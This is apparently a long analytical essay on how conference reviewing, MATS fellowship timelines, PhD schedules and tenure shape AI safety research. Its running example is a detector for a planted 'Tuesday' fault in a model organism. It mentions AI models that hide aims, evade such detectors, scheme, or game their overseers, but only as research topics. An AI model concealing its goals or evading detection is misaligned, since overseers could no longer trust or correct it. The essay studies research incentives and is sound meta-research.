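| Concept & Feasibility | Full validation of the idea | A highly novel idea with strong support and the potential to change the field | A new way to look for hidden aims, with a first test |
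| Negative Results | A remedy | A surprising and important failure, with an analysis of its causes | The detector's failure against evasive models, once the fellow can explain it |

The last type seems well suited to the fellow's evasion experiments, but reviewers must find the failure surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular belief. Many safety researchers already suspect that a detector of planted faults would fail against a model that hides them. An experiment that confirmed their suspicion could be important and still count as unsurprising. The fellow would have to show that enough other people expected such detectors to work.

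NeurIPS's Concept & Feasibility type also has a high bar. When NeurIPS announced its paper types in April 2026, its examples for this one were a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a neural network design, and a 2013 paper on a method for fitting statistical models to large datasets. Both papers left much untested but reported good performance on the tests they included. A researcher with a new approach to hidden aims in AI models may have no agreed test on which to show good performance.

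ECCV, a European computer vision conference, has also told reviewers to judge papers by their declared type. But organisers write such rules partly because reviewers do not already behave that way. NeurIPS tells its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment, to the advantage of mainstream approaches. It reminds them that "new approaches can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results" and that not every paper needs extensive experiments. This is stronger evidence for the complaint than the workshop discussions, because the organisers run the review process and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, though they give no numbers.

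None of these sources compares safety papers with others, so it is unclear whether safety papers suffer more than, say, unusual work on image recognition. Someone could read public reviews and count how often reviewers mark down a safety paper for a missing baseline. At NeurIPS this would miss many relevant cases, because reviews of rejected papers, unlike those of accepted ones, are published only if the authors agree. An experiment would be more convincing. Organisers could send the same paper to two sets of reviewers, once with the comparison table in the main text and once with the evasion experiments there instead. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so this may be feasible.

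### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety paper can mislead its readers even if its score is correct and its comparison is fair. Suppose researchers measure honesty by asking models factual questions that people often get wrong. A larger model knows more, so it gives more true answers and scores higher, even if it is no more willing to report what it believes. A method that makes models better at everything would also raise the score, and its inventors could publish the gain as progress on honesty.

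In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for this problem. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general ability into a single capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as general ability does. Many of the safety benchmarks, but not all, correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used to train the models. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

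A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But developers would have raised the score anyway by building better models, so a higher score is poor evidence that a safety researcher has contributed anything.

Even if success at detecting the Tuesday fault is unrelated to a model's general ability, it might reveal nothing about hidden aims. Reviewers can fairly easily check for a correlation with general ability by asking authors to report general ability next to the safety score, but this wouldn't show whether a planted fault resembles an aim that arose by itself.

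### What baselines catch

Reviewers have good reasons to insist on baselines. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how Melis and colleagues re-examined improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. The gains came from more careful tuning of the settings, and with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite a 2009 study by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that information retrieval papers had repeatedly reported improvements over the same weak baselines without making meaningful progress overall.

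The Tuesday detector could fail in a similar way. A filter that searches chemistry questions for the word "Tuesday" would catch the planted fault almost every time without looking inside the model. If the detector does no better than the filter, it may have learned only to recognise a day of the week, so a reviewer who demands this comparison is helping the fellow with the target problem. Comparing the detector with four others that share this weakness would not reveal it. A new state-of-the-art score would not rule out a simpler explanation, so it is useful for reviewers to ask whether one could produce the same score.

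Lipton and Steinhardt similarly suggest that reviewers should prefer a simple idea that improves performance, presented with two negative results, to a combination of three ideas that achieves the same improvement without testing which idea mattered. They also accept that high standards can hold back original ideas, which tend to be more speculative, and would rather see an idea published in breach of their guidelines than not shared at all.

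### Arguments without experiments

Some conferences have a separate track for arguments. ICML's 2026 call for position papers asked for viewpoints on what the field should do, and reviewers did not have to agree with them. Reviewers judged whether a paper stated a clear position, supported it with reasoning and evidence where appropriate, showed that it mattered, was likely to start a constructive discussion, answered credible opposing views, proposed plausible next steps, communicated well, and covered the relevant literature and events. Benchmark results were not among these eight criteria. Papers also had to discuss opposing views in a separate section of the main text and take a position that was non-obvious and falsifiable.

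A researcher could use this track to argue that the field should stop treating the detection of planted faults as evidence about hidden aims. Alice's account of why the obvious approaches to eliciting latent knowledge fail would be harder to place. ICML discourages submitting technical papers with only a minor persuasive element to the track, so she would have to turn her analysis into a recommendation. At NeurIPS, she could submit it as theory if she could prove that the approaches fail, or as a negative result if enough people had expected them to work. A careful technical argument that meets none of these conditions has no clear venue.

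The position track also has a deadline, which was 28 January in 2026, and it can accept few papers. When NeurIPS piloted a track of its own in 2025, it accepted 40 of roughly 500 eligible position papers, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. The organisers deliberately kept the pilot small and the two sets of papers differ, so the gap does not show that reviewers dislike arguments. On these figures, though, a researcher who needed an accepted paper that year had better odds submitting benchmark results to the main track.

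## Ten-week fellowships and how a project is cut to fit

Conference reviewers see the Tuesday detector only after its author has made the most important choices. Many newcomers to AI safety make such choices during a fellowship, often in the first two weeks. MATS has published more about its fellows' projects than most similar programmes have, so we can follow how fellows narrow a large question to fit a single term.

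According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the current ten-week term runs from 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London. The summer term lasted 12 weeks and was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned. Fellows work 40 hours a week, so a ten-week project gets about 400 hours of a fellow's time. In Drew, Kidd and Vaughan's *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week with their mentor, which would come to about 20 hours over ten weeks.

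### Who picks the question

MATS chooses its mentors first, and the mentors then choose their fellows, so the research questions available in any term depend mostly on which mentors MATS has accepted. For winter 2023–24, the executive team asked how much a mentor's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and whether it could lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one, neither of which favours quick results.

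Streams, which are groups of fellows working on the agenda of one or more mentors, differ in how projects are chosen. In 2023–24, most mentors helped shape their fellows' projects, while some assigned a topic or handed out a list. The 2026 streams include all of these arrangements.

| Stream in 2026 | Who chooses the project | What is left to the fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors | How to carry it out |
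| Science of scheming | The mentors set the direction | Details of the experiments, in discussion with the mentors |
| Anthropic | Researchers pitch projects, and fellows may pitch their own | Ranking the projects after about a week of trying them |
| Alignment Research Center (mathematical explanations of neural networks) | Mentor and fellow, guided by the centre's goals | A preference among projects, and most fellows work on several |
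| Agent foundations (theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system) | Mentor and fellow, starting from the mentor's current research | Some choice of topic, which they aim to settle by week 2 |
| AI for biosecurity | The fellow, if the mentor agrees | The whole project, within or near the mentor's themes |

Fellows can still study hidden aims in a ten-week term. The scheming stream covers AI systems that game their overseers or pretend to share their developers' aims. One of its suggested projects uses "model organisms", which are models with planted misbehaviour like the Tuesday fault. Another would measure how readily the most advanced current models put pleasing their overseers ahead of what their developers intended. That project does not need a planted fault, but it is still limited to models that exist today.

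MATS also influences the mix of researchers before the term begins. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. In the track for experimental work, an early stage of selection used a weighted score:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the chosen streams, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who scored 80 on everything would get 80 overall with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. The rule is reasonable, since a mentor with ten weeks presumably wants someone who can start at once. But it counts against the physics postdocs Wentworth would like to recruit, at least if they apply to do experiments.

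### From pitch to poster

Suppose a fellow arrives on 28 September wanting to know whether a highly capable AI model would hide its goals, and joins a stream that works like Anthropic's. The fellow and the project details are invented, but the timetable is real.

The mentors' agenda concerns current models, since nobody has the highly capable one. Before the term starts, the fellow plans to use a small model, because MATS gives autumn fellows $8,000 a month for computing and experiments on a small model finish overnight. The project no longer includes the first difficulty, although the time limit mainly explains why the model is small, not why it is current.

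**Week 1.** Researchers pitch their projects, and the fellow has about a week to try some out. The fellow spends three days looking for an aim that a model acquired without anyone planting it. Nothing turns up, and the fellow can't tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. Planting the Tuesday fault takes an afternoon, and by Friday a first detector is picking it up. The fellow ranks the second project as much safer. Choosing it drops two more difficulties, because the misbehaviour was planted and the fellow knows the answer in advance.

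In week 2, MATS assigns the projects, and the researcher who pitched the detector becomes the primary mentor, with the main say over milestones. The fellow had hoped to plant several related faults that together somewhat resembled a goal. The mentor points out that each fault needs its own training data and suggests starting with one.

In weeks 3 to 5, the detector works on the first model and the fellow has to submit a research plan. In 2023–24 this plan had to describe a threat from AI, explain how the research would help to reduce it, and set out a project with specific and achievable goals. Ten former fellows graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat, 40 for the explanation and 40 for planned activities and outputs. A plan about hidden aims could do well on the first two parts, which carry 60 points, but it would be harder to name outputs to expect by December. The fellow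 had wanted to train models to evade the detector, but cannot say how long that will take, so the plan mentions it under future work.

In weeks 6 to 9, a colleague offers to plant a fault and keep it secret. This would take two weeks to set up, so the fellow declines and compares the detector with two rivals instead. Some evidence suggests that real fellows feel similar time pressure. In winter 2023–24, MATS held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise safety research. The median fellow attended four, and more than half wanted fewer. One fellow said it was much harder to spare half a day as deadlines approached, and suggested holding more of the discussions early in the term. Others found the discussions too basic, so deadlines were not the only reason.

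In week 10, the fellow presents a poster to other fellows and outside researchers. When fellows gave ten-minute talks in 2024, the audience could award up to 50 points for what they had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The poster lists the five assumptions behind the detector in one line at the bottom.

By the end of the second week, this fellow had dropped four of the five difficulties that separated the detector from the target problem, and had not yet produced a result worth showing. Little of this came from rushing at the end. The mentors made some of these choices and the fellow made the rest, each for a sensible reason. In a two-year project, failing to find an unplanted aim after three days would have been a much weaker reason to stop looking.

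### The extension as a gate

The extension starts about two weeks after the main term ends, so a fellow who wants one has to look promising by week ten, and in practice earlier. In winter 2023–24, MATS based its decisions on the mentor's endorsement, whether the fellow had secured outside funding, and the grade on a research plan submitted halfway through the term, in week five. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants that it would rely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, which have been a proposal or plan and then a poster.

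Blind reviewers know only what the fellow has submitted. If a fellow spent the term searching for an unplanted aim and came to understand the problem much better, reviewers would have to recognize that progress from a poster with no positive result. The mentor could explain it in an endorsement, so the mentor's opinion of failed attempts matters a great deal.

Extensions have become easier to get, and they are longer. In spring 2024, 36 of the 63 fellows (57%) got extensions of about four months, and they generally needed a grant from an outside funder. MATS now funds the extensions, and about 75% of fellows get one. If those fellows stay for six months after a 12-week term, extensions account for 62% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

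MATS also does not expect a finished result at week ten. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that fellows generally felt they had just begun to build momentum by then and were far from publishable results. The MATS gate is therefore much more forgiving than the one in the invented cohort, where everyone without a result had to leave. MATS judges promise, so an unfinished project on hidden aims could in principle qualify.

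A fellow could also use the detector to pass the gate and then return to the original question. A 12-month extension is about as long as five ten-week terms, and five terms gave a researcher in the invented cohort a 23% chance of a result on the target problem. But almost all the fellows in 2024 wanted the extension to continue research they had already begun. They described the main term as a time for exploring ideas and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. So the extra time mostly went to questions that fellows had chosen under the ten-week deadline.

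The fellow with the Tuesday detector might still use the extension to train the models to evade it, which would restore one of the missing difficulties. Whether that happens depends partly on the conference calendar. In 2024 the NeurIPS deadline of 22 May fell about seven weeks into the extension, and such deadlines shaped what fellows focused on. MATS considered setting optional milestones to match them. Fellows who continue after the autumn 2026 term will have about five weeks of the extension before the ICML deadline of 22 January. That is probably enough time to complete a table of comparisons, but not to work out why some models evade the detector.

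Fellows look for jobs after the extension. In a survey of 16 fellows near the end of the 2024 extension, nearly all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Of 18 who answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended, three had no work. Several worried that they lacked the research experience to be credible candidates. A fellow with this worry has a good reason to finish the paper before starting on anything harder.

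### Other fellowships

Many programmes besides MATS have short terms. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including LASR Labs, SPAR, the Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows programme, and found that most last less than six months. Some are much smaller than MATS, with 12 to 16 people in a LASR cohort and 30 at ARENA. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in 2026. In 2024, MATS put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. Even if the estimate is much too high, habits learned in fellowships could soon become the norm in the field.

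The programmes also share mentors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, ran Astra at the same time as MATS in winter 2023–24, and some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme. This makes it harder to treat the programmes as independent tests of how to choose a project, because the same mentor might propose the same questions to a fellow who moved from one to another.

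According to *ERA's Theory of Change*, the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge exists to teach skills, let fellows explore careers and introduce them to people in the field, with hands-on research as a means to these ends. In such a programme, a project that drops most of the difficulties of its target problem is not necessarily a failure, and the number of papers may be a poor measure of success.

### What papers and jobs cannot show

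When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded organisations or research teams. It also reported that its 446 fellows to date had written or co-written more than 150 papers, or about one paper for every three fellows. Several fellows may share a paper, so we can't tell from this ratio how many left with one, but it suggests that ten weeks' work does not always produce a paper.

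Surveys of alumni find more publications because they count more kinds and cover a longer period. In a 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 40% and 33% of respondents in the two most recent cohorts had published anything, compared with at least 64% in every earlier cohort covered. This may be because publication takes longer than a term. But each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

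None of these figures shows what the papers were about. A paper on the Tuesday detector counts as much as one on why a model might conceal its aims, and a researcher who gave up studying concealment to work on the detector still belongs to the 80%. The job figure is relevant to the fear that short fellowships drive people out of safety altogether, because most of the alumni counted have stayed. If the fellowship terms do steer people towards easier problems, they mostly do so within the field.

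Thomas-Walters points out that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who did not take part, even though all of them keep records of rejected applicants. Alumni who work in safety might have done so anyway, particularly the 30% who told MATS that they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that the programme may be measuring its selection of talented, motivated people and reporting it as the effect of the fellowship. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, replied under the article that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that they would never have arrived otherwise.

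By MATS's classification, interpretability accounted for 52% of fellows' talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 term, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, for 37%. Drew and colleagues thought this was too much and planned to recruit more mentors in evaluations, oversight and control. But two interpretability talks may differ widely in how close they come to a target problem. The mix of subjects is also little evidence of how the ten-week limit affects projects, since MATS largely determined the mix when it chose the mentors.

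The same retrospective has better evidence on what fellowships displace. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of fellows chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose it with a mentor, 21% chose work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% chose classes. So at most 37% of fellows gave up other alignment research to attend, and we don't know how much of that research concerned target problems. For the rest, even a very small project meant more safety research that winter than they would otherwise have done. Kidd similarly argues that the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor takes an interest in them.

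Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The study could also measure effects on the choice of problem if readers who did not know who had been admitted classified what each applicant wanted to work on when applying and what they were working on at the end. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Even then, the study would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its mentors and friendships. To isolate the effect of time, researchers could compare fellows who received 6-month extensions with similar fellows who received 12 months.

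### How the programmes answer

MATS sees researchers as its main product and their projects as a way to train them. Drew and colleagues say that the programme tries to develop technical depth, a broad knowledge of the field and "taste", which includes knowing when to abandon a line of research. One mentor told them that becoming a good researcher partly takes hours of work, even if some of them go into projects that fail. This is a good defence of the Tuesday detector as a first project, because a beginner who spent ten weeks making no progress on hidden aims might have learned less about running experiments.

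But a first project also teaches people what a good project looks like. At the end of the summer 2023 term, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career than at the start. In winter 2023–24 the number fell, although over 60% still named it. Drew and colleagues think this was because fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction, which matched their impression of the cohort. This is good for the fellows' careers, but less clearly good for their research taste. Someone whose approaches to a hard problem keep failing will also change direction repeatedly. MATS staff have said that some mentors play down output and encourage frequent changes for this reason. Those mentors have to persuade fellows to take a risk that employers may not reward.

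The programmes can also answer that mentors look after the long-term agenda, so each fellow needs to supply only one piece. One cohort could build the Tuesday detector, the next could train models to evade it, and a third could repeat the work on larger models with secretly planted faults. With three cohorts a year, this would take about a year, and no fellow would need more than one term. In a similar case, one mentor credits an earlier MATS cohort with starting a line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. A short fellowship can also lead to an organisation that outlasts it. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, would not exist without MATS. However, these are the most successful cases, and the people describing them took part.

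When Drew and colleagues surveyed the mentors, far fewer than expected said that the programme had advanced their particular agenda. They attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than ten weeks allowed. Mentoring also took time from other research, since 74% of mentors who responded would otherwise have spent that time on the same projects they pursued outside MATS. A mentor who gives up some of their own slow research to supervise four short projects may make less progress on the agenda, at least until the fellows can continue it themselves.

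Someone also has to organise the handover of work from one fellow to the next. The 2024 extension retrospective describes new fellows who set out to extend a former fellow's research without at first knowing about that person or being in touch with them. MATS concluded that its research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, should do more to introduce people working in similar directions. Without an introduction, a new fellow may spend the first weeks of a ten-week term learning what the former fellow already knew.

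## PhD timelines, publication counts and the tenure clock

US computing graduates take a median of 5.7 years to finish a PhD, so a student could spend three years studying hidden aims in AI models, fail, and still write a thesis about something else. But other people judge the student's work several times before the thesis committee meets, and having a paper helps each time.

### The short clocks inside a PhD

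Suppose the fellow with the Tuesday detector starts a PhD in September 2027 and finishes in May 2033. The fellow must first find a supervisor, and supervisors look at what applicants have published. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, applicants without several relevant papers struggle to find a supervisor, as Kann, Dudy and McCarthy write in *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022). A paper on the detector would help the fellow's application more than three months spent learning why hidden aims are hard to study.

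Many students also intern at technology companies in the summer. For an internship in summer 2029, the student would probably apply in autumn 2028, ideally with a paper that NeurIPS had accepted that September. If NeurIPS keeps its deadline in early May, that paper is due eight months after the student arrives. A student who instead began a three-year project on the first day would apply for the first two internships without a new paper.

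Universities usually want applications for academic jobs in the autumn or winter before the job starts, so the last useful NeurIPS deadline would be in May 2032, a year before the degree. That leaves 56 months, or 47 if the student does three internships of three months each. With those internships, a thesis of three papers allows less than 16 months per paper on average, including any revising and resubmitting.

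None of these dates is binding. A patient supervisor might let the student skip the internships and publish nothing for two years, and a student who wants to work at a safety nonprofit can ignore the academic hiring calendar. But a student who wants to keep every option open has less than a year before the first deadline, even in a long PhD.

### Sixteen weeks of writing

Kann and colleagues argue that NLP researchers spend their time badly, partly because each author writes too many papers. Junior researchers in particular feel pressure to publish many papers, because the number of publications often matters more than their quality in hiring. Among the 14 most productive first authors in 2021, one had nine papers at the most prestigious NLP conferences, two had six, and eleven had five. Counting all venues, the top three had 16, 7 and 7.

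Kann and colleagues assumed that each paper takes one week of full-time writing, which they considered conservative. On that assumption, the most prolific author would have spent 16 weeks of the year writing, nearly a third of it. This is an estimate, not a measurement, and it describes an extreme case. By the same arithmetic, a student who writes two papers a year would spend two weeks writing, so writing time can't be the main way publication counts steer ordinary students.

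Their other arguments are more relevant to the choice of problem. They say the race to publish leaves researchers little time to ask whether their current project is worthwhile, and that many avoid ambitious projects for fear of having nothing to publish. They also describe "quick research questions", which bring the researcher the largest short-term gains, and cite a 2022 review by Baden and colleagues, which found that most NLP research on text analysis dealt with easy problems. They argue that people who work on superficial questions tend to have more successful careers, and that newcomers copy them. This combines a selection effect with a treatment effect, much like the simulated labs that spread their own methods. But theirs is a position paper, and its evidence that easy problems are common does not show that the pressure to publish is the cause.

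One suggested remedy is to limit the number of papers a first author can submit. A limit would remove the reward for a student's fourth small paper and might encourage the student to combine it with the others. It would not help a student whose single ambitious project fails, unless hiring committees also gave credit for good work that fails.

Paper counts have kept rising since 2022, with AI professors averaging more than 4.5 papers a year, and AI tools may raise them further. FQxI's article *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. Researchers who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The most productive researchers may simply have adopted AI first. If the tools do make papers quicker to produce, committees could respond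 by expecting more of them or by paying less attention to the count. These figures don't show which response is more common, or whether PhD applicants need more papers now than in 2022.

### The least publishable unit

A *least publishable unit* is the smallest piece of a research project that can be published as its own paper. People usually use the term with some irony, and they call dividing work this way salami slicing. In *Evaluation by Citation*, van Wesel (2015) credits the term to the journalist William Broad, who wrote "The publishing game" for *Science* in March 1981. According to van Wesel, Broad reported that papers were getting shorter, author lists were getting longer, and researchers preferred four short papers to one long one. The phrase may be older than the article, since Broad was describing existing habits.

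*Publish and perish*, a piece in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, repeats one of Broad's examples. James Watson became an associate professor at Harvard with 18 publications, including the paper on the structure of DNA, whereas most later candidates would need at least 50 or even 100.

There is some evidence that researchers split single studies into several papers. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, a digest of studies on misconduct, summarises Kostoff's 2006 analysis of articles about fractals. Studies that would once have made one comprehensive paper had become several papers on the same problem, each covering a different range of parameters. This was far more common than outright duplication, which was rare. Budd and Stewart (2015), in *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, looked at medical researchers and found that each had several publications from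 a single grant. This is weaker evidence, because a large grant can pay for several separate studies.

Dividing a project can also be good practice. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* places the cases on a spectrum, from analyses that answer distinct questions planned in advance to slices that add publications but little knowledge. Publishing the Tuesday detector's results one model size at a time is slicing in Kostoff's sense. It wastes reviewers' time, but readers can put the pieces back together. The problem is more serious for alignment when each piece needs its own simplifying assumption to stand alone.

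### One question as one paper or four

A university student could study whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity can find an aim the model is hiding. The student would work with models much smaller than the ones that worry researchers most, which removes one of the problem's five difficulties from the start. The other four are that the aim lies behind many behaviours, nobody planted it, the model evades the detector, and the testers do not know what they are looking for.

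In the first version of the project, the student spends three years building a test that includes all four difficulties and publishes one paper. In the second, the student publishes a paper every nine months, each adding one difficulty to the original Tuesday test.

| Paper | Month | Difficulty it includes | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | An aim behind several behaviours | The student planted the aim and knows what it is, and the model does not hide it |
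| 2 | 18 | A model that evades the detector | The model has a single planted fault, which the student knows |
| 3 | 27 | Testers who do not know the fault | A colleague planted a single fault, and the model does not hide it |
| 4 | 36 | Misbehaviour that nobody planted | It is a single behaviour, the student knows what it is, and the model does not hide it |

Each of the four difficulties can be present or absent, so there are 16 possible tests. The four papers and the original project cover five of them. The three-year paper covers only one, but it is the one closest to the target problem. Together, the four papers mention every difficulty, but none shows what happens when all four occur at once.

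To see why this matters, suppose the original detector caught 90% of faults, and each of the four papers reports 80%. If each difficulty reduces the detector's success by the same proportion regardless of the others, the rate with all four present would be

0.9 × (0.8 / 0.9)⁴ ≈ 0.56

The combined effect of these difficulties may well be worse than that. In the second paper, the student knows the fault and can keep adjusting the detector until it copes with the evasion, which testers who don't know the fault cannot do. A detector that scores 80% in both the second and third papers could therefore fail almost completely against an evasive model with an unknown fault. Readers could not tell this from four abstracts that each report 80%.

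The four papers have a scientific advantage because they test each difficulty separately. If the three-year test fails, the student may not be able to tell which difficulty was responsible. The sensible plan would be to run the small tests and then combine them in a fifth paper. The student who began the PhD in September 2027 would have 20 months left for this, less any internships. But the fifth paper is the hardest to finish, and a reviewer could call it incremental because its components have already been published.

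For the student's career, several small papers are much safer than one large one. If each small paper has an 80% chance of acceptance within the PhD and the large one has a 40% chance, a student with four small papers has a 0.2% chance of ending up with none, compared with 60% for a student with one large paper. These numbers are again invented, and the calculation treats the small papers as independent. To prefer the large project, a student would have to care a great deal about its result or expect judges to value one such paper far more than several small ones.

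Van Wesel reports that evaluators have begun to care less about the number of publications and more about their impact, usually measured by citations. Longer papers receive more citations in most fields studied, so this shift makes it less attractive to split one study into several papers. But judging by citations can also favour a convenient detector that many other students can build on over a careful test that few can repeat.

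### What changes when professors get tenure

Academics who continue after the PhD eventually face a tenure decision, and nothing later in their careers is comparable. If the tenure clock pushes them towards small, safe projects, their work should change once the clock stops.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines across the sciences, engineering and social sciences. Its main sample is people promoted from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015, a step that usually comes with tenure. The study compares each person's publications in the five years before promotion and the five years after. Everyone in the sample had published at least once in each period.

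On average, publication rates rose steeply before tenure and peaked the year before it. The pattern was the same for people who got tenure six years after their PhD and people who got it after fourteen, so the timing followed the tenure decision rather than time since the PhD. Hardly anyone stopped publishing after tenure, but output fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. In the other disciplines, where research mostly happens in large groups with doctoral students and grants, output stayed close to its peak, and most individuals published more after tenure than before.

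Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. After tenure, professors published fewer hits per year, and hits made up a smaller share of their papers. The share of novel papers rose after tenure, with novel papers defined as those citing combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly all continued with at least one earlier topic.

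The researchers see support in the study for the idea that security frees people to take risks. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), a magazine article from the business school where several of them work, Giorgio Tripodi says that organisations wanting innovation should offer some security. But the data also fit the view that the tenure clock kept people productive, since professors wrote more and more papers while it ran and produced their most cited work before it ended. Tripodi's colleague Benjamin Jones describes both phases as features of the system, with output growing under the clock and exploration coming afterwards.

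Both readings assume that tenure caused the change, which the study cannot establish. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break in the tenure year, so the rise could also reflect experience or a larger research group. The fall in hits may be partly an effect of who gets tenure. If two equally good professors each write a famous paper at a random point in their careers, the one whose paper comes early is more likely to get tenure and therefore to enter the sample. Tenured professors would then have more hits before tenure than after it, even if none of them changed how they worked. The main sample also leaves out people who failed to get tenure, although they might reveal the most about what tenure decisions filter out.

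Tripodi and colleagues tried to separate tenure from other influences by comparing these professors with graduates of similar PhD programmes who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined US government organisations such as national laboratories. None of the comparison groups showed the sharp change in output, so the publication peak probably has something to do with tenure, but they warn that people on the tenure track differ from the others to begin with.

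Individual careers also vary a lot around the average. In a study of nearly 2,500 computer science professors in the US and Canada, reported by Inside Higher Ed, average output peaked early and then declined slowly, but only 20% of individual professors followed that curve. Output most often peaked five years after hiring, which fits a tenure clock, though only about half of senior professors had reached their peak by then.

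Even if tenure does lead to more novel work, that work may not be more difficult. A paper on the Tuesday detector that cited journals in neuroscience and accounting might score as highly novel. A fall in highly cited papers might be no loss to alignment if the earlier hits were widely used benchmarks and the later papers were slow attempts at the target problem. Nobody has sorted the papers in this study by how hard their questions were.

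### When researchers change field

Taking up a harder problem often means leaving the subject one knows. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study in *Nature*, measured what such moves cost. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited before and calculated

pivot = 1 − similarity

A pivot of 0 means the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means there is no overlap. Across millions of papers and patents, the impact of new work fell steeply as the pivot grew. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

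People might change field because their careers are already going badly, which would produce a penalty even if the move didn't cause it. The COVID-19 pandemic is a partial check on this, because it suddenly drew many researchers into a new subject for reasons that had little to do with their careers, and they faced a penalty too.

This suggests that a physicist who takes up alignment will probably have less impact with their first papers than they would have had with papers in physics. That somewhat supports MATS's practice of marking down applicants from distant fields and is a problem for Wentworth's plan to recruit people with a physicist's training. But Wentworth wants people who can see a way to begin on hard problems, and a citation average is weak evidence of how often that happens. Alignment is also a young field, so many of the established researchers the physicist competes with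 changed subject recently themselves.

The penalty also depends on a person's own past work, so someone who stays in alignment for several years gradually stops counting as an outsider. A newcomer's work is furthest from their past work at the start, which is also when they are evaluated if they are on a fellowship or a short postdoctoral contract. A physicist with five years might recover from weak early papers, while one with ten weeks would be evaluated during the hardest part of the transition.

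A mathematician can move into alignment with less retraining by choosing a problem close to mathematics, such as proving that certain detectors must miss some evasive models. This may be the best use of the mathematician's skills, but it is also a version of the streetlight effect if they chose the problem mainly because it requires no new skills.

Among the roughly 5,000 professors in the tenure study who began a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more often hits than later papers on the old one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because these professors had succeeded in starting something new, the new topic could be close to their earlier work, and they kept an old topic going. A tenured mathematician who adds an alignment project to an existing programme would be in a similar position, but the data include almost no one comparable to a postdoc who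 gives up physics altogether.

### Researchers without a tenure clock

Many AI safety researchers work at nonprofits or companies, or live on a series of grants. These positions don't lead to tenure, so we shouldn't expect the same rise and sharp break in output. The closest groups in the tenure study are researchers in government organisations and other posts outside the tenure track, whose output changed smoothly. They are still an imperfect match, since a national laboratory may offer more job security than a nonprofit that depends on a few donors.

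These researchers never face a tenure review, but they also never get the security that follows it. After seven years on publishable problems, a professor can spend ten studying hidden aims, while someone on yearly grants has to persuade a funder again each year. If security is what frees people to take risks, many AI safety researchers may remain permanently in the position of a professor without tenure. Alternatively, the repeated reviews may keep them productive. We can't tell from the tenure data which is closer to the truth for a nonprofit, especially as safety researchers may care more about the outcome of their work than the average professor does.

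The tenure clock can also affect doctoral students. An assistant professor needs papers from them, so they may work to their supervisor's deadline as well as their own. Van Wesel suggests that doctoral students also pick up their supervisor's style of publishing and come to see practices such as salami slicing as normal. A student could take these habits to a safety nonprofit after graduating, even if nobody there counts papers.

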